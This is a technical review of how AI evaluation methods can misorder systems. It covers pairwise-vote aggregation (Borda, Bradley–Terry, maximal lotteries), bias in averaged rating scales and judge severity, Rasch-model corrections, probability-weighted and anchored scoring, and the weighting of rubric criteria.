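Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much benefit a ranking can lose in the worst case. They assume that values lie between 0 and 1 and that each judge votes according to a personal Bradley–Terry model, with the value gap multiplied by a sensitivity β. The key quantity is

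L = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

With one vote per judge and a large pool, no method can guarantee more than 1/L of the best achievable average benefit. Choosing the item with the highest Borda score guarantees at least 1/L², and this guarantee weakens as judges become more decisive. If β is 1, judges choose an item worth 1 over an item worth 0 only 73% of the time, and the Borda guarantee is 85%. If β is 5, they choose it 99% of the time, and the guarantee falls to 16%. These guarantees are minimums, and typical losses may be much smaller. In the table, A still delivers 64% of B's benefit.

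A maximal lottery picks an item at random, with probabilities set so that no rival beats its pick more than half the time. It achieves the best possible guarantee, which is 39% when β is 5. It wouldn't help in the table, though, because with only two items it picks the one the majority prefers.

### Rare failures in a high win rate

The same numbers apply if the table's rows are prompts instead of judges. System A gives a slightly better answer on 60% of prompts and a useless one on the other 40%, so it wins most comparisons even though its users are worse off on average.

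Rarer failures are harder to notice in pairwise votes. Suppose system X is better than system Y by 0.02 units on 95% of prompts and worse by 1 unit on the other 5%. X wins 95% of comparisons, which is a lead of about 510 points on Chatbot Arena's scale. But X is worse on average, by 0.031 units per prompt, because its wins add 0.019 and its failures subtract 0.05.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method using only better-or-worse choices can always find the most preferred model, because those choices don't record how much each prompt matters. In their three-prompt example, one model wins two prompts by 0.2 each, while the other avoids a critical medical error on the third, an advantage worth 100. The proof concerns a single developer's preferences, so the problem doesn't depend on disagreement between judges.

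Asking more judges about the same two answers would not show how strongly they prefer one to the other. As Whitfill and Slocum point out, almost everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and almost everyone will prefer accurate health advice to dangerous advice. Both win rates are close to 100%, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large. Judges' hesitation is only a rough guide to how strongly they prefer an answer, because it depends on how easy a difference is to see as well as on how much it matters.

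### How the pool changes the order

A Borda score averages over opponents, so it can change when the set of opponents changes. Suppose a third system, C, joins A and B. The 60% of judges who prefer A to B rank A first, the other 40% rank A last, and 70% of all judges prefer B to C. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each opponent. B wins 40% against A and 70% against C, an average of 55%, so A leads. If two exact copies of C are added, A's average stays at 60%, but B's rises to (40 + 3 × 70)/4, or 62.5%. B now leads, although no judge has changed their mind about A or B and a majority still prefers A to each opponent.

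*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that changing how often each item appears has the same effect. In one example, raising a third item's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. Those two were almost tied beforehand, at 49.8% against 50.2%, so the example shows how a reversal can happen but is little evidence of how common reversals are.

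Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys in the United States to estimate how much each political group valued each answer option. They then calculated Borda scores with different mixes of options. Changing the mix could alter the order of the options on 306 questions (20%), but not on the rest. It could alter the top option on 136 (9%). For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the weight between options was enough to alter the order. These rates come from survey options and modelled preferences, so they may not carry over to AI-generated text.

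Near-copies are likely in a pool of generated texts, because one model often produces many versions of the same answer. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) tested their effect in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, using descriptions of Paris and having GPT-4o-mini simulate three kinds of judge who valued food, art and romance differently. A reward model trained on the original descriptions scored those about romance highest, but after the researchers added near-copies, those about art scored highest.

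Their remedy weights each text by the share of the space of possible texts that lies closer to it than to any other text in the pool. Near-copies then share a single weight, and in the Paris test the scores barely moved. Halpern and colleagues note that the method depends on a sensible measure of how similar two texts are. Procaccia and colleagues caution that their test doesn't show how often near-copies cause trouble in practice.

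### Which order should the evaluator want?

An evaluator may still have good reason to use the majority's ordering. Counting votes gives each judge an equal say, however strongly they feel, and avoids deciding whether a unit of benefit to one person equals a unit to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who give the Pell Grant example, also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Shirali and colleagues favour average benefit as the default but describe the choice as a social and policy question, not purely a technical one.

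Whether to rank texts by majority vote should depend on how much the minority stands to lose. If judges disagree about tone or layout, the minority loses little, and the majority's order is a reasonable target. If they disagree about an omitted deadline or a wrong dose, a 60% win rate is a poor reason to rank the text with that error first.

With more than two items, though, the Borda order can miss both targets. Siththaranjan and colleagues constructed this case:

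| Item | Value to judges | Average value | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60%, 0 for 40% | 6.0 | 60% |
| B | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 25% |

A beats B and C by 60 to 40 each, and B beats C by 90 to 10. In every pair, the majority prefers the option with the higher average value, but B has the highest Borda score because it beats C by such a wide margin.

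Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda score rewards answers that many judges find acceptable and penalises those that divide opinion. That suits an evaluator who wants a compromise. Critics object that the score favours bland answers. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which one third of readers strongly want a long summary, one third strongly want a short one, and the rest slightly prefer a medium one. The medium summary has the highest Borda score but the lowest average value.

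An evaluator who wants the majority's order can replace the votes on each pair with a single vote for the majority's choice before fitting the model. According to Halpern and colleagues, developers often do this to remove noise when training AI systems. Doing so also changes the target from the Borda order to the Copeland order, which puts A first in the table above.

### Recovering the missing information

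To rank by average benefit, evaluators need more than votes, and the most direct approach is to ask how strong each preference is. Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs of answers. Answering took roughly 6% to 10% longer than just choosing. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on the choices alone. The comparison favours the first model because it was trained on the quantity being tested, but it does show that the amounts were more than noise.

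The payments were hypothetical, and judges have a reason to exaggerate if they know larger amounts count for more. Whitfill and Slocum also suggest dividing each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation. This stops people who name large sums from dominating, but it removes any real difference in how much people care.

An easier step is to record which votes came from the same judge. Suppose the votes on a pair split 50–50. If everyone is indifferent, a judge who sees the pair twice will give the same answer only half the time. If two camps hold strong opposite views, almost every judge will repeat their first answer. Anonymous single votes can't distinguish these cases. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per judge are enough to identify the kinds of judges and how common each kind is. They add that the time a judge takes to choose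 may also indicate how strong the preference is.

Evaluators can also rank systems separately for each group of judges. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* does this for Arena votes by language family. The overall top five systems moved by 5 to 14 places on average, and xAI's Grok-4 fell to 52nd among users of Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew. The rankings by language also fitted the votes better than the overall ranking.

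Splitting the votes leaves fewer for each comparison. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* divides votes on 15 systems by the voter's ethnic group, and the smallest group cast 1,392. Fifteen systems form 105 pairs, so that group has about 13 votes per pair, far too few to detect a narrow preference.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) keeps a single ranking of 28 systems but models demographic groups separately and weights them to match the US and UK censuses. Its main score is the expected number of points a system would earn from playing every other system once, which is a Borda score in another form. The weighting makes the voters more representative, but the votes still don't record how strong each preference is.

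Judges sometimes disagree because the question is incomplete. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, cite earlier findings that people agree on only about 65% of pairwise choices, and argue that many prompts omit facts that would determine which answer is better. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the reader is a doctor. Pitis and colleagues propose specifying the reader or purpose first, then judging the answers for that case. The evaluator can then explicitly choose how to combine the cases, by Borda score or by average benefit, though average benefit requires scores that are comparable between cases.

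When nobody recorded the context of the votes, a distributional model can at least indicate where judges disagree, because it estimates a range of values for each text instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on a mix of votes for the more helpful answer and votes for the less harmful one. They tested the models on 187 pairs of answers to prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A standard model scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of pairs. A distributional model that ranked answers by the bottom 1% of their estimated range placed the harmful answer higher in 13%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

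Ranking by the low end of the range is cautious and suits cases where a bad answer could do serious harm, but it doesn't recover average benefit. The two imaginary populations that split 50–50 would give a distributional model identical data, so the model would estimate the same range for B in both.

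## What does an average of rating-scale scores converge to?

Votes record which text is better but not by how much. Scores seem to record both, because a judge can give one text a 9 and another a 3. Whether average scores rank the texts by average quality depends on how judges turn quality into numbers. Rubrics with several criteria also need weights, but the problems below arise even when each text gets a single score.

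Suppose that a judge's score for a text is

score = f(q) + e.

Here q is the quality the judge perceives, f is the judge's own way of converting quality into a number on the scale, and e is noise with mean zero. As scores accumulate, the noise averages out and the mean score converges to the mean of f(q), but the evaluator usually wants the mean of q.

The difference may not affect the ranking of individual texts. If the judges perceive the same quality, every judge scores every text, and higher quality never lowers a score, then a better text may tie with a worse one but can't rank below it. Ranking systems is riskier, because each system's average covers texts of varying quality. The order by mean score is certain to match the order by mean quality only if f is a straight line, so that each extra unit of quality adds the same amount to the score anywhere on the scale.

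### A reversal caused by rounding

Suppose quality runs from 0 to 5, and a judge rounds it up to the next whole number. System X always writes texts of the same quality, while system Y varies:

| System | Quality of its texts | Average quality | Scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3.0 always | 3.0 | 3 always | 3.0 |
| Y | 3.1 half the time, 2.1 otherwise | 2.6 | 4 half the time, 3 otherwise | 3.5 |

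Y has the higher average score even though X is better on average. Adding more texts, or more judges who round the same way, would only make Y's lead look more certain.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky show that the order reverses if the worse system's extra gain from rounding exceeds the better system's lead in average quality. Here, rounding adds 0.9 to each of Y's texts and nothing to X's, so Y's extra gain exceeds X's lead of 0.4. Rounding up adds between 0 and 1 to each text's quality, so it can't reverse the order of two systems whose average quality differs by a full point or more. But smaller gaps are common, because new systems often improve only slightly on old ones.

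Noise can prevent the reversal if it enters before the judge rounds. Suppose the perceived quality of each text varies uniformly within half a point of its true quality. X's texts then get a 3 half the time and a 4 half the time, for an average of 3.5. Y's better texts average 3.6 and its worse ones 2.6, so Y averages 3.1 and X correctly ranks first. A perfectly consistent judge would round each text the same way every time, so averaging repeated scores would not correct the error.

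### Ordinal and interval scales

An ordinal scale shows only order, so a 4 is better than a 3 by an unknown amount. Averaging assumes an interval scale, on which equal differences in score also mean equal differences in quality. The judge in the rounding example used evenly spaced steps, but real judges may not. Suppose the scores 1 to 5 stand for qualities of 0, 2, 4, 4.5 and 5. System X gets a 3 on every text, and system Y gets a 2 on half its texts and a 5 on the rest. Y has the higher average score, 3.5 against 3, but X has the higher average quality, 4 against 3.5.

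Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a survey of 38 papers that used rating scales to evaluate generated text. Thirty-one treated the steps between ratings as equal, and only one gave a reason. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, cite earlier statistical work showing that this practice can reverse the direction of an estimated effect, and they stress that more data won't fix the problem.

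If X has at least as large a share of its texts as Y at 2 or above, at 3 or above, and so on up the scale, then X's average is at least as high as Y's under any numbering that keeps the scores in order. Evaluators can check this without knowing the size of the steps between scores. If X has the larger share at some of these cutoffs and Y at others, as in the example, the ranking depends on the size of the steps.

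### Strict and lenient judges

Judges also differ in severity, the tendency to give lower scores than other judges to the same texts. Suppose a lenient judge adds a point to each text's quality and a harsh judge subtracts one:

| Text | Quality | Lenient judge | Harsh judge | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose a harsh judge and a lenient judge score two texts, A and B, and A is better. If both judges score both texts, their severity shifts the two averages equally and the order is right. If the harsh judge scores only A and the lenient judge scores only B, A gets a 6 and B gets a 7, so the order is wrong. Having each judge score the same text again would not help. Assigning judges to texts at random turns severity into noise, but that noise shrinks with the number of judges, not with the number of scores each judge gives.

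Differences in severity can be large. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve AI judges score the same 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Relative to the human marks, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points higher and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points lower. Yet every judge's correlation with the human marks fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Adding a constant to all of a judge's scores doesn't change that correlation, so either model could rank all the essays about equally well. But if each model scored half of them, the 219-point difference in severity would often outweigh the difference in quality between two essays scored by different models.

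Each judge scored every essay three times, which made its scores more stable but no less severe. Updating a model can also change its severity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator who used 4.5 to score older systems and 4.6 to score newer ones could therefore rank the newer systems too low.

On four sets of English essays, the gap between the most lenient and the most severe AI judge was 15% to 33% of the score range, while two trained human markers differed by about 1%. By contrast, *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) found that average strictness varied more among human raters than among AI raters. The AI scores were still less reliable than the human scores, at 0.71 against 0.81 with two writing tasks and two raters.

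Severity may also depend on the quality of the text, in which case no single constant can correct a judge's scores. In Sunkavalli's English data, the AI judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones in two of the four sets, showed no such pattern in a third, and were harsher on weak ones in the fourth.

### Narrow ranges and favourite numbers

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, describe another habit, centrality (or central tendency), in which a judge uses only the middle of the scale. A judge who keeps to 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale makes good and bad texts look more alike than they are. The opposite habit, extremity, exaggerates the differences.

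AI judges often bunch their scores at a few numbers. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, asked AI models to rate political texts from 1 to 9. When rating how negative campaign advertisements were, Llama 3.3 70B gave most of them a 1 or an 8. On scales from 0 to 100, models often choose multiples of 5 or 10. The training data may be partly responsible. In one large collection, "25 percent" appears about five times as often as "24 percent" or "26 percent".

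When scores bunch at a few values, texts of different quality receive the same score. If the judge gives a text the same number every time, averaging repeated scores can't break those ties.

### Why averages across people need agreed end points

Even if every judge scores every text, judges who use more of the scale have more influence on the average. Suppose one judge gives text A 90 out of 100 and text B 30, while two others each give A 45 and B 55. A averages 60 and B about 47, although two of the three judges prefer B. If the first judge really gains six times as much from getting their preferred text as each of the others does, A has the higher average benefit. If the other two simply avoid extreme numbers, B may be the better text. The scores don't show which explanation is correct.

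Ethayarajh and Jurafsky draw on a 2003 result by Craig Boutilier, who proved that scores are comparable across people if everyone agrees on which outcomes are best and worst and on the value of each. In machine translation, evaluators can come close to meeting this condition by showing judges a correct translation and an incorrect one. Open-ended tasks such as writing stories have no single best answer that everyone could use as the top of the scale.

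### The GPT-3 story experiment

In 2022, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested averaged ratings on stories by four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 (Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci, from smallest to largest), which newer models have surpassed. Ninety crowdworkers each received five prompts, and each prompt came with one story by each model and one by a person. The workers knew that some stories were written by people and some by AI, but not which.

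Each crowdworker rated one story by each writer from 1 to 5. After reading all 25 stories, they also estimated the chance that one writer was better than another, a method Ethayarajh and Jurafsky call system-level probabilistic assessment. The researchers averaged these estimates and tested whether the average differed from 50%.

Earlier research led them to expect five results. Readers should prefer each model to the next smaller one, prefer the human writers to Ada, and have no preference between the human writers and Davinci. Asterisks in the table mark differences that were statistically significant:

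| First writer | Second writer | Expected winner | Average estimated chance that the first is better | First writer's lead in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage | Ada | Babbage | 68.8%* | 0.64* |
| Curie | Babbage | Curie | 63.0%* | 0.32 |
| Davinci | Curie | Davinci | 57.5%* | 0.24 |
| Ada | Human | Human | 42.0%* | −0.82* |
| Human | Davinci | Neither | 54.4% | −0.39* |

The system-level method recovered all five expected results, and the averaged ratings recovered two. The averaged ratings did put the four models in the expected order, but two of the gaps were too small to be statistically significant. This looks more like noise than convergence on a wrong order. The comparison also favoured the system-level method, because people had read five stories by each writer before estimating the chances but rated only one.

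Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that the failures can't be due to a shortage of data, because they calculate that their tests were almost certain to detect effects of the size they observed. That is hard to reconcile with the results, since tests that powerful should have detected the two gaps.

The expected order is uncertain. Larger models often write more coherently, but readers don't necessarily prefer their stories. Size may also not have been the only difference between the models, since Davinci had a later version number than the other three. The expected tie between Davinci and the human writers was based on a study in which people couldn't tell their texts apart, but two texts can be equally hard to identify without being equally good. The researchers also cut the human stories so that none was longer than the longest AI story for the same prompt. Some may have lost their endings,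 which could explain their lower ratings. The experiment shows that the two methods can lead to different conclusions, but it's weak evidence about which one was right.

### Adjusting for the judge

The simplest correction is to standardise each judge's scores by subtracting the judge's average and dividing by the judge's standard deviation. This removes constant differences in severity and differences in how widely judges spread their scores, provided that the judges saw texts of similar quality. If one judge got all the best texts, standardising would erase those texts' real advantage. Standardising also doesn't correct for unequal differences in quality between adjacent points on the rating scale.

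The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, estimates the quality of the texts and the severity of the judges together. In the version that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use,

log [P(score k) / P(score k − 1)] = θ − δ − ρ − τ.

Here θ is the quality of the text, δ is the difficulty of the criterion, ρ is the judge's severity, and τ is the threshold between the two scores. The formula resembles the Bradley–Terry model, except that it compares the text with a threshold instead of another text. Suppose θ is 1, δ is 0, and τ is 0.5 for the step from 3 to 4. A judge with severity 0 is then about 1.6 times as likely to give a 4 as a 3, and a judge with severity 1 is about 0.6 times as likely. The model estimates the thresholds from the data, so the steps don't have to be equal.

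The Rasch model needs judges whose assignments overlap, just as pairwise rankings need comparisons that link all the texts. Otherwise, the data can't show whether one group of texts is worse or its judges are harsher.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to an OpenAI dataset in which 15 trained raters scored news summaries from 19 sources, mostly AI models. The AI model T5 had the highest raw average. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the summaries written by people.

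Differences in rater severity probably don't explain the change on their own, because most raters had scored all 19 summaries of each article they read. The adjustment for unequal thresholds may have contributed. Fitting the model separately to each source may have too, since separate fits don't automatically share a zero point. The study shows that the adjustment matters, but it had no independent standard for judging whether the new order was better.

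Sunkavalli did have human marks as a reference, and tested a simpler correction that subtracts each judge's average error on a sample of human-marked essays. The typical error on other essays fell from 191 points to 167 with a sample of ten essays and to 160 with 100. Correcting for severity left most of the error because the judges also disagreed with the human marks about individual essays.

The standard Rasch correction also depends on assumptions that are doubtful for AI judges. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that analysts typically assume each judge is equally severe toward every text and throughout the marking, but the severity of AI judges varied with essay quality and changed after updates. *Rating the Raters* (2026) explains that the Rasch tradition requires the data to fit the model, so a poor fit is a warning about the scores and not just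 a reason to choose a more flexible model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits separate Rasch models to human and AI ratings of summaries, then checks the prediction errors and whether the raters used all five scores.

Katoch and colleagues combine a Rasch model for scores with a Bradley–Terry model for comparisons. In their simulations of 30 systems, the combined model usually recovered the true order from less data than plain averages and win rates did. When the schedule was uneven, the accuracy of the simpler methods levelled off well below that of the combined model, even with the largest samples. They caution that removing known biases doesn't prove that the corrected score measures the intended quality.

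### Finer scores

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend continuous scales, such as 0 to 100, to avoid rounding. This helps with judges who use the whole range, but an AI judge that tends to give multiples of ten still rounds.

Evaluators can get a finer score from an AI judge by using the probabilities that it assigns to each possible answer:

weighted score = Σ s × P(s) / Σ P(s),

where the sums run over every score s on the scale. Suppose the model gives one text a 60% chance of a 6, a 30% chance of a 7 and a 10% chance of a 5. For another text, the chances of a 7 and a 5 are the other way round. The most likely score is 6 for both, but the weighted scores are 6.2 and 5.8. The weighted score is what the average of repeated random draws from those probabilities would converge to. It removes that noise in a single step, but any bias in the probabilities remains.

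Licht and colleagues tested this on three kinds of political text, using a reference order based on people's pairwise choices. Comparisons by AI models gave better measurements than the models' plain scores, but weighted scores usually did at least as well as comparisons. For example, when the prompt included five worked examples, the weighted scores of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B had Spearman correlations with the reference of 0.87, 0.92 and 0.66 on the three tasks, compared with 0.84, 0.87 and 0.56 for the same model's comparisons. The result is more convincing because the reference also came from comparisons. However, the texts weren't AI-generated, and the models are now old.

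Weighting does little when the model is almost certain of one number. Llama 3.3 70B's scores for the advertisements stayed bunched after weighting. They still had a rank correlation of about 0.90 with the reference, but their typical error was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 for Qwen-2.5-72B. This may not matter to an evaluator who only wants to sort the texts, but it matters to one who averages the scores to rank systems, because those averages depend on the distances between scores.

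Closed models may not provide the probabilities the formula needs. OpenAI's GPT-4o returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely answers, and at least one of the nine scores was missing for more than 90% of texts. Averaging many sampled scores is a slower alternative.

### Anchor texts

Anchor texts are examples that show judges what particular scores mean. Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing*, tested them on 183 texts in which Belgian primary-school pupils explained to an alien what a school is. Two student raters scored each text against five anchors with fixed scores of 70, 85, 100, 115 and 130. The average of their scores had a reliability of 0.91. Comparative judgment by groups of six reached a reliability of 0.82 with training and 0.79 without it. Its scores correlated with the anchored ones at 0.87 and 0.81, respectively.

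These results show that scoring with anchors can be very consistent, but not that the anchors caused the consistency, because no group scored without them. Bouwer and colleagues also standardised each rater's scores before calculating reliability, so the 0.91 doesn't reflect differences in how severely raters scored. The anchors didn't eliminate central tendency, since the anchored scores clustered more closely around the middle than the comparative ones.

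The study also offers a rare check on whether the steps of a scale are equal. The anchors were 15 points apart by design. When the trained group compared them with the other texts, the anchors kept their order, but the gaps between them, starting from the lowest anchor, were 20, 4, 13 and 10 points.

AI models can write their own anchors. In Lawrence, Williamson and Shelton (2025), *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too*, a model writes the worst and best answers it can to a prompt, then fills in three levels between them. An AI judge compares each new text with all five anchors, and the text's score is

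Σ i × [P(better than anchor i) − P(worse than anchor i)],

where i runs from 1 for the worst anchor to 5 for the best. With Llama-3 8B as the judge, the average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.34 under plain scoring to 0.37 on summaries, from 0.35 to 0.46 on dialogue, and from 0.25 to 0.43 on stories. The lead over probability-weighted scoring was smaller, at 0.05, 0.01 and 0.05.

The probabilities mattered as much as the anchors. When Lawrence and colleagues replaced the probabilities with a single sampled verdict per anchor, the correlation on summaries fell from 0.37 to 0.09, and even 1,000 samples raised it only to 0.36. They tested only small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so stronger judges may gain less. The method also needs a new set of anchors for every prompt and every quality. The "best" anchor for a story is only one model's example of a good story, so judges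 may still disagree about where the top of the scale lies.

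## How do a rubric's criteria and weights change the ordering?

Many rubrics written in 2025 and 2026 avoid uneven scales by asking only yes-or-no questions. Each prompt has its own list of criteria, written by experts or by an AI model. An AI judge decides separately whether a text meets each criterion, and a program adds up the weights of the criteria it meets. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes two collections in which people wrote an average of 10.4 criteria for each general prompt and 18.0 for each science or mathematics prompt.

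The usual formula is

score = Σ w × v / (sum of the positive weights),

where w is a criterion's weight and v is 1 if the text meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Negative weights penalise faults. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, has its rubric writers choose weights from −3 to +3. A weight of +3 marks something without which the answer is fundamentally flawed, +1 marks a nice extra, and −3 marks an error serious enough to make the answer harmful.

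This score gives the intended ordering if four conditions hold. The criteria must cover everything the evaluator means by quality, the judge must decide each one correctly, and the weights must match the criteria's importance. Meeting one criterion must also add the same value whatever else the text does. *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) points out that evaluators usually take this last condition for granted.

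A rubric can order two texts correctly even if its weights are wrong. If text A has every merit that text B has, plus one more, and no extra faults, A ranks above B under any positive weights. The exact weights matter only when each text is better than the other in some respect.

### Missing and overlapping criteria

Suppose the rubric for the tenancy question has three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer X | Answer Y |
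|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to write to the landlord | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains where to take a dispute | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Uses plain language | 1 | Yes | No |
| Score | | 6/6 | 5/6 |

Only Y gives the deadline for a claim, but the rubric has no criterion for that. If it had one worth 3 points, Y would win by 8/9 to 6/9.

Criteria missing from a rubric can change the score gap between two texts by at most those criteria's total weight. If they are worth 3 points, they could reverse a 1-point lead but not a 4-point lead. However, evaluators rarely know how much weight is missing. Rezaei and colleagues prove a similar limit for AI training, where the error in each step is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria.

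AI-written rubrics can miss about half of the criteria that experts write. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared criteria written by the model GLM-4.7-Flash with experts' criteria for the same prompts. A plain list covered 52% of the experts' criteria by one AI judge's count and 42% by another's. When the model built a tree, splitting broad qualities into narrower ones, coverage rose to 57% and 44%. The model also found some valid criteria that the experts had left out.

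Overlapping criteria cause the opposite problem by counting one merit several times. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan et al., 2026) illustrates this with a question about longer hours. A rubric might give one point each for explaining the benefits, explaining the drawbacks, "makes a recommendation", "takes a clear position" and "advises what to do". An answer that explains the benefits and drawbacks gets 2 points out of 5, and an answer that only makes a recommendation gets 3. Merging the last three criteria into one reverses the order, with the first answer getting 2 out of 3 and the second getting 1 out of 3.

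Near-copies of a criterion distort a rubric much as near-copies of a text distort a Borda score. One remedy is to reduce the weights of criteria whose scores tend to rise and fall together. This can reduce the weights too much, because good writers often meet both of two criteria that describe separate merits.

### Small merits against vital ones

Yang and colleagues also give a case in which minor criteria outweigh a vital one. When asked for the capital of France, one model answers Paris, while another names the wrong city but includes a heading and a friendly closing. If correctness, the heading and the closing are worth one point each, the wrong answer wins 2 to 1. Correctness needs a weight of more than 2 to prevent this, and with ten minor criteria it would need more than 10. Adding minor criteria makes the vital one less important unless the rubric writer also raises its weight.

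Fatal flaws make this problem more serious. Suppose a patient with a penicillin allergy asks how to treat an infection. The rubric gives 1 point for each of ten small merits and subtracts 3, the largest penalty on *MoReBench*'s scale, for recommending amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. An answer with all ten merits and the dangerous recommendation scores 7/10, while a safe answer with six merits scores 6/10. A penalty of 5 would correct the order of these two answers, but only a penalty above 10 guarantees that every safe answer outranks every dangerous one.

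A simpler solution is a hard gate, which puts every text with the flaw below every text without it. The *Open Rubric System* allows this for requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit.

Some orderings can't be produced by any set of weights. Suppose a tenant needs either a mediator or a court, and a template letter is a useful extra. An answer that names a mediator and includes the letter is better than one that names both a mediator and a court, so the letter must weigh more than the court. But an answer that names only a court is better than one that contains only the letter, so the court must also weigh more than the letter, which is a contradiction.

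Dhole and colleagues handle such cases by having an AI model turn the rubric into a computer program, which can express alternatives, prerequisites and overrides. For instance, if a prompt mentions a penicillin allergy, the program can reward a response for recommending other antibiotics and penalise it for recommending amoxicillin without a warning.

On three benchmarks, the best of the researchers' nine programs picked the preferred answer in 53%, 91% and 75% of pairs, compared with 52%, 76% and 62% for Qwen3-30B judging by the written criteria. On the medical benchmark, only one of the nine programs beat the written criteria. The experiment is also weak evidence for one criterion overriding another, because each criterion became a separate function and the researchers added the results.

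### How common are badly weighted rubrics?

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, examined 60 rubrics that people had written for professional and computing tasks. For each task, GPT-5.5 played five different experts and voted on whether each criterion was essential. Criteria with at least three votes counted as core. The researchers then calculated how much of the full score a text could keep after failing one core criterion and satisfying the rest of the rubric:

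retained score = largest value of 1 − |w| / Σ|w|,

where w is the weight of the failed criterion, the sum covers all criteria, and "largest" means the core criterion that is cheapest to fail.

The average was 0.950. In a typical rubric, a text that fails the lowest-weighted core criterion can outrank one that meets every core criterion but loses more than 5% of the score on minor points. This isn't always a fault, because if a rubric had twenty equally important criteria, failing any one of them would leave 95% even with perfect weights.

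A better test is whether more essential criteria carry more weight. Across the 48 rubrics where Aich and colleagues could calculate it, the average Spearman correlation between a criterion's weight and its share of the simulated experts' votes was only 0.195. In 10 of these rubrics the correlation was negative, so less essential criteria tended to carry more weight. Some of the disagreement may reflect mistakes by GPT-5.5, which simulated the experts, rather than by the rubric writers.

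The same study lists nine ways a rubric can fail, including missing, redundant and compound criteria, vague wording, criteria that are easy to game, and misplaced weights. To test whether measurements could tell these faults apart, the researchers planted eight of them in the 60 rubrics, making 720 damaged versions. In the main test, a simple statistical classifier identified the planted fault 75.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. The comparison favored the classifier, which used the change from the undamaged rubric, while Claude saw only one version of the rubric.

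The ninth fault, misplaced weights, was much harder to notice from the criteria themselves. Aich and colleagues moved weight from the core criteria to the others, reducing the core criteria's share from 72% to 8%. Sixteen of their 17 general quality measures didn't change, because the wording of the criteria stayed the same. Reviewing criteria one by one therefore doesn't check whether the weights are right.

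### Nominal and effective weight

A criterion's nominal weight is the weight written in the rubric. Its effective weight is how much it influences the ordering, which also depends on the texts and the judge.

A criterion that every text meets adds the same amount to every score, so it has no effect on the order, however large its weight. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests AI agents on building financial spreadsheets, has 129 criteria. When all of them apply, the weights range from 0.08% for the right file extension to 10.36% for an accurate final calculation. If every agent got the calculation right but some used the wrong extension, only the extension, of these two criteria, would affect the ranking.

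Suppose 99% of texts meet a criterion worth 10 points, and 50% meet another worth 3. Two randomly chosen texts differ on the first criterion about 2% of the time and on the second 50% of the time. On average, the second criterion contributes 1.5 points to the gap between two texts, compared with 0.2 for the first.

*MBABench-2.0* applies a "discrimination discount" to nine criteria, shifting some of their weight to other criteria in the same category. The discount makes sense for routine checks that nearly every text passes, but it would be a mistake for a rare, dangerous error, which should decide the order when it occurs.

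Judges' errors also change the criteria's effective weights. Suppose a rubric gives equal weight to a format criterion and a tone criterion. For format, the judge says yes to 95% of texts that meet the criterion and 5% of those that don't. For tone, the figures are 65% and 45%. On average, meeting the format criterion adds 0.90 of its weight to the total and meeting the tone criterion adds 0.20, so format counts four and a half times as much as tone. Although the errors look like noise on each criterion, they bias the total, and collecting more verdicts with the same error rates won't correct that.

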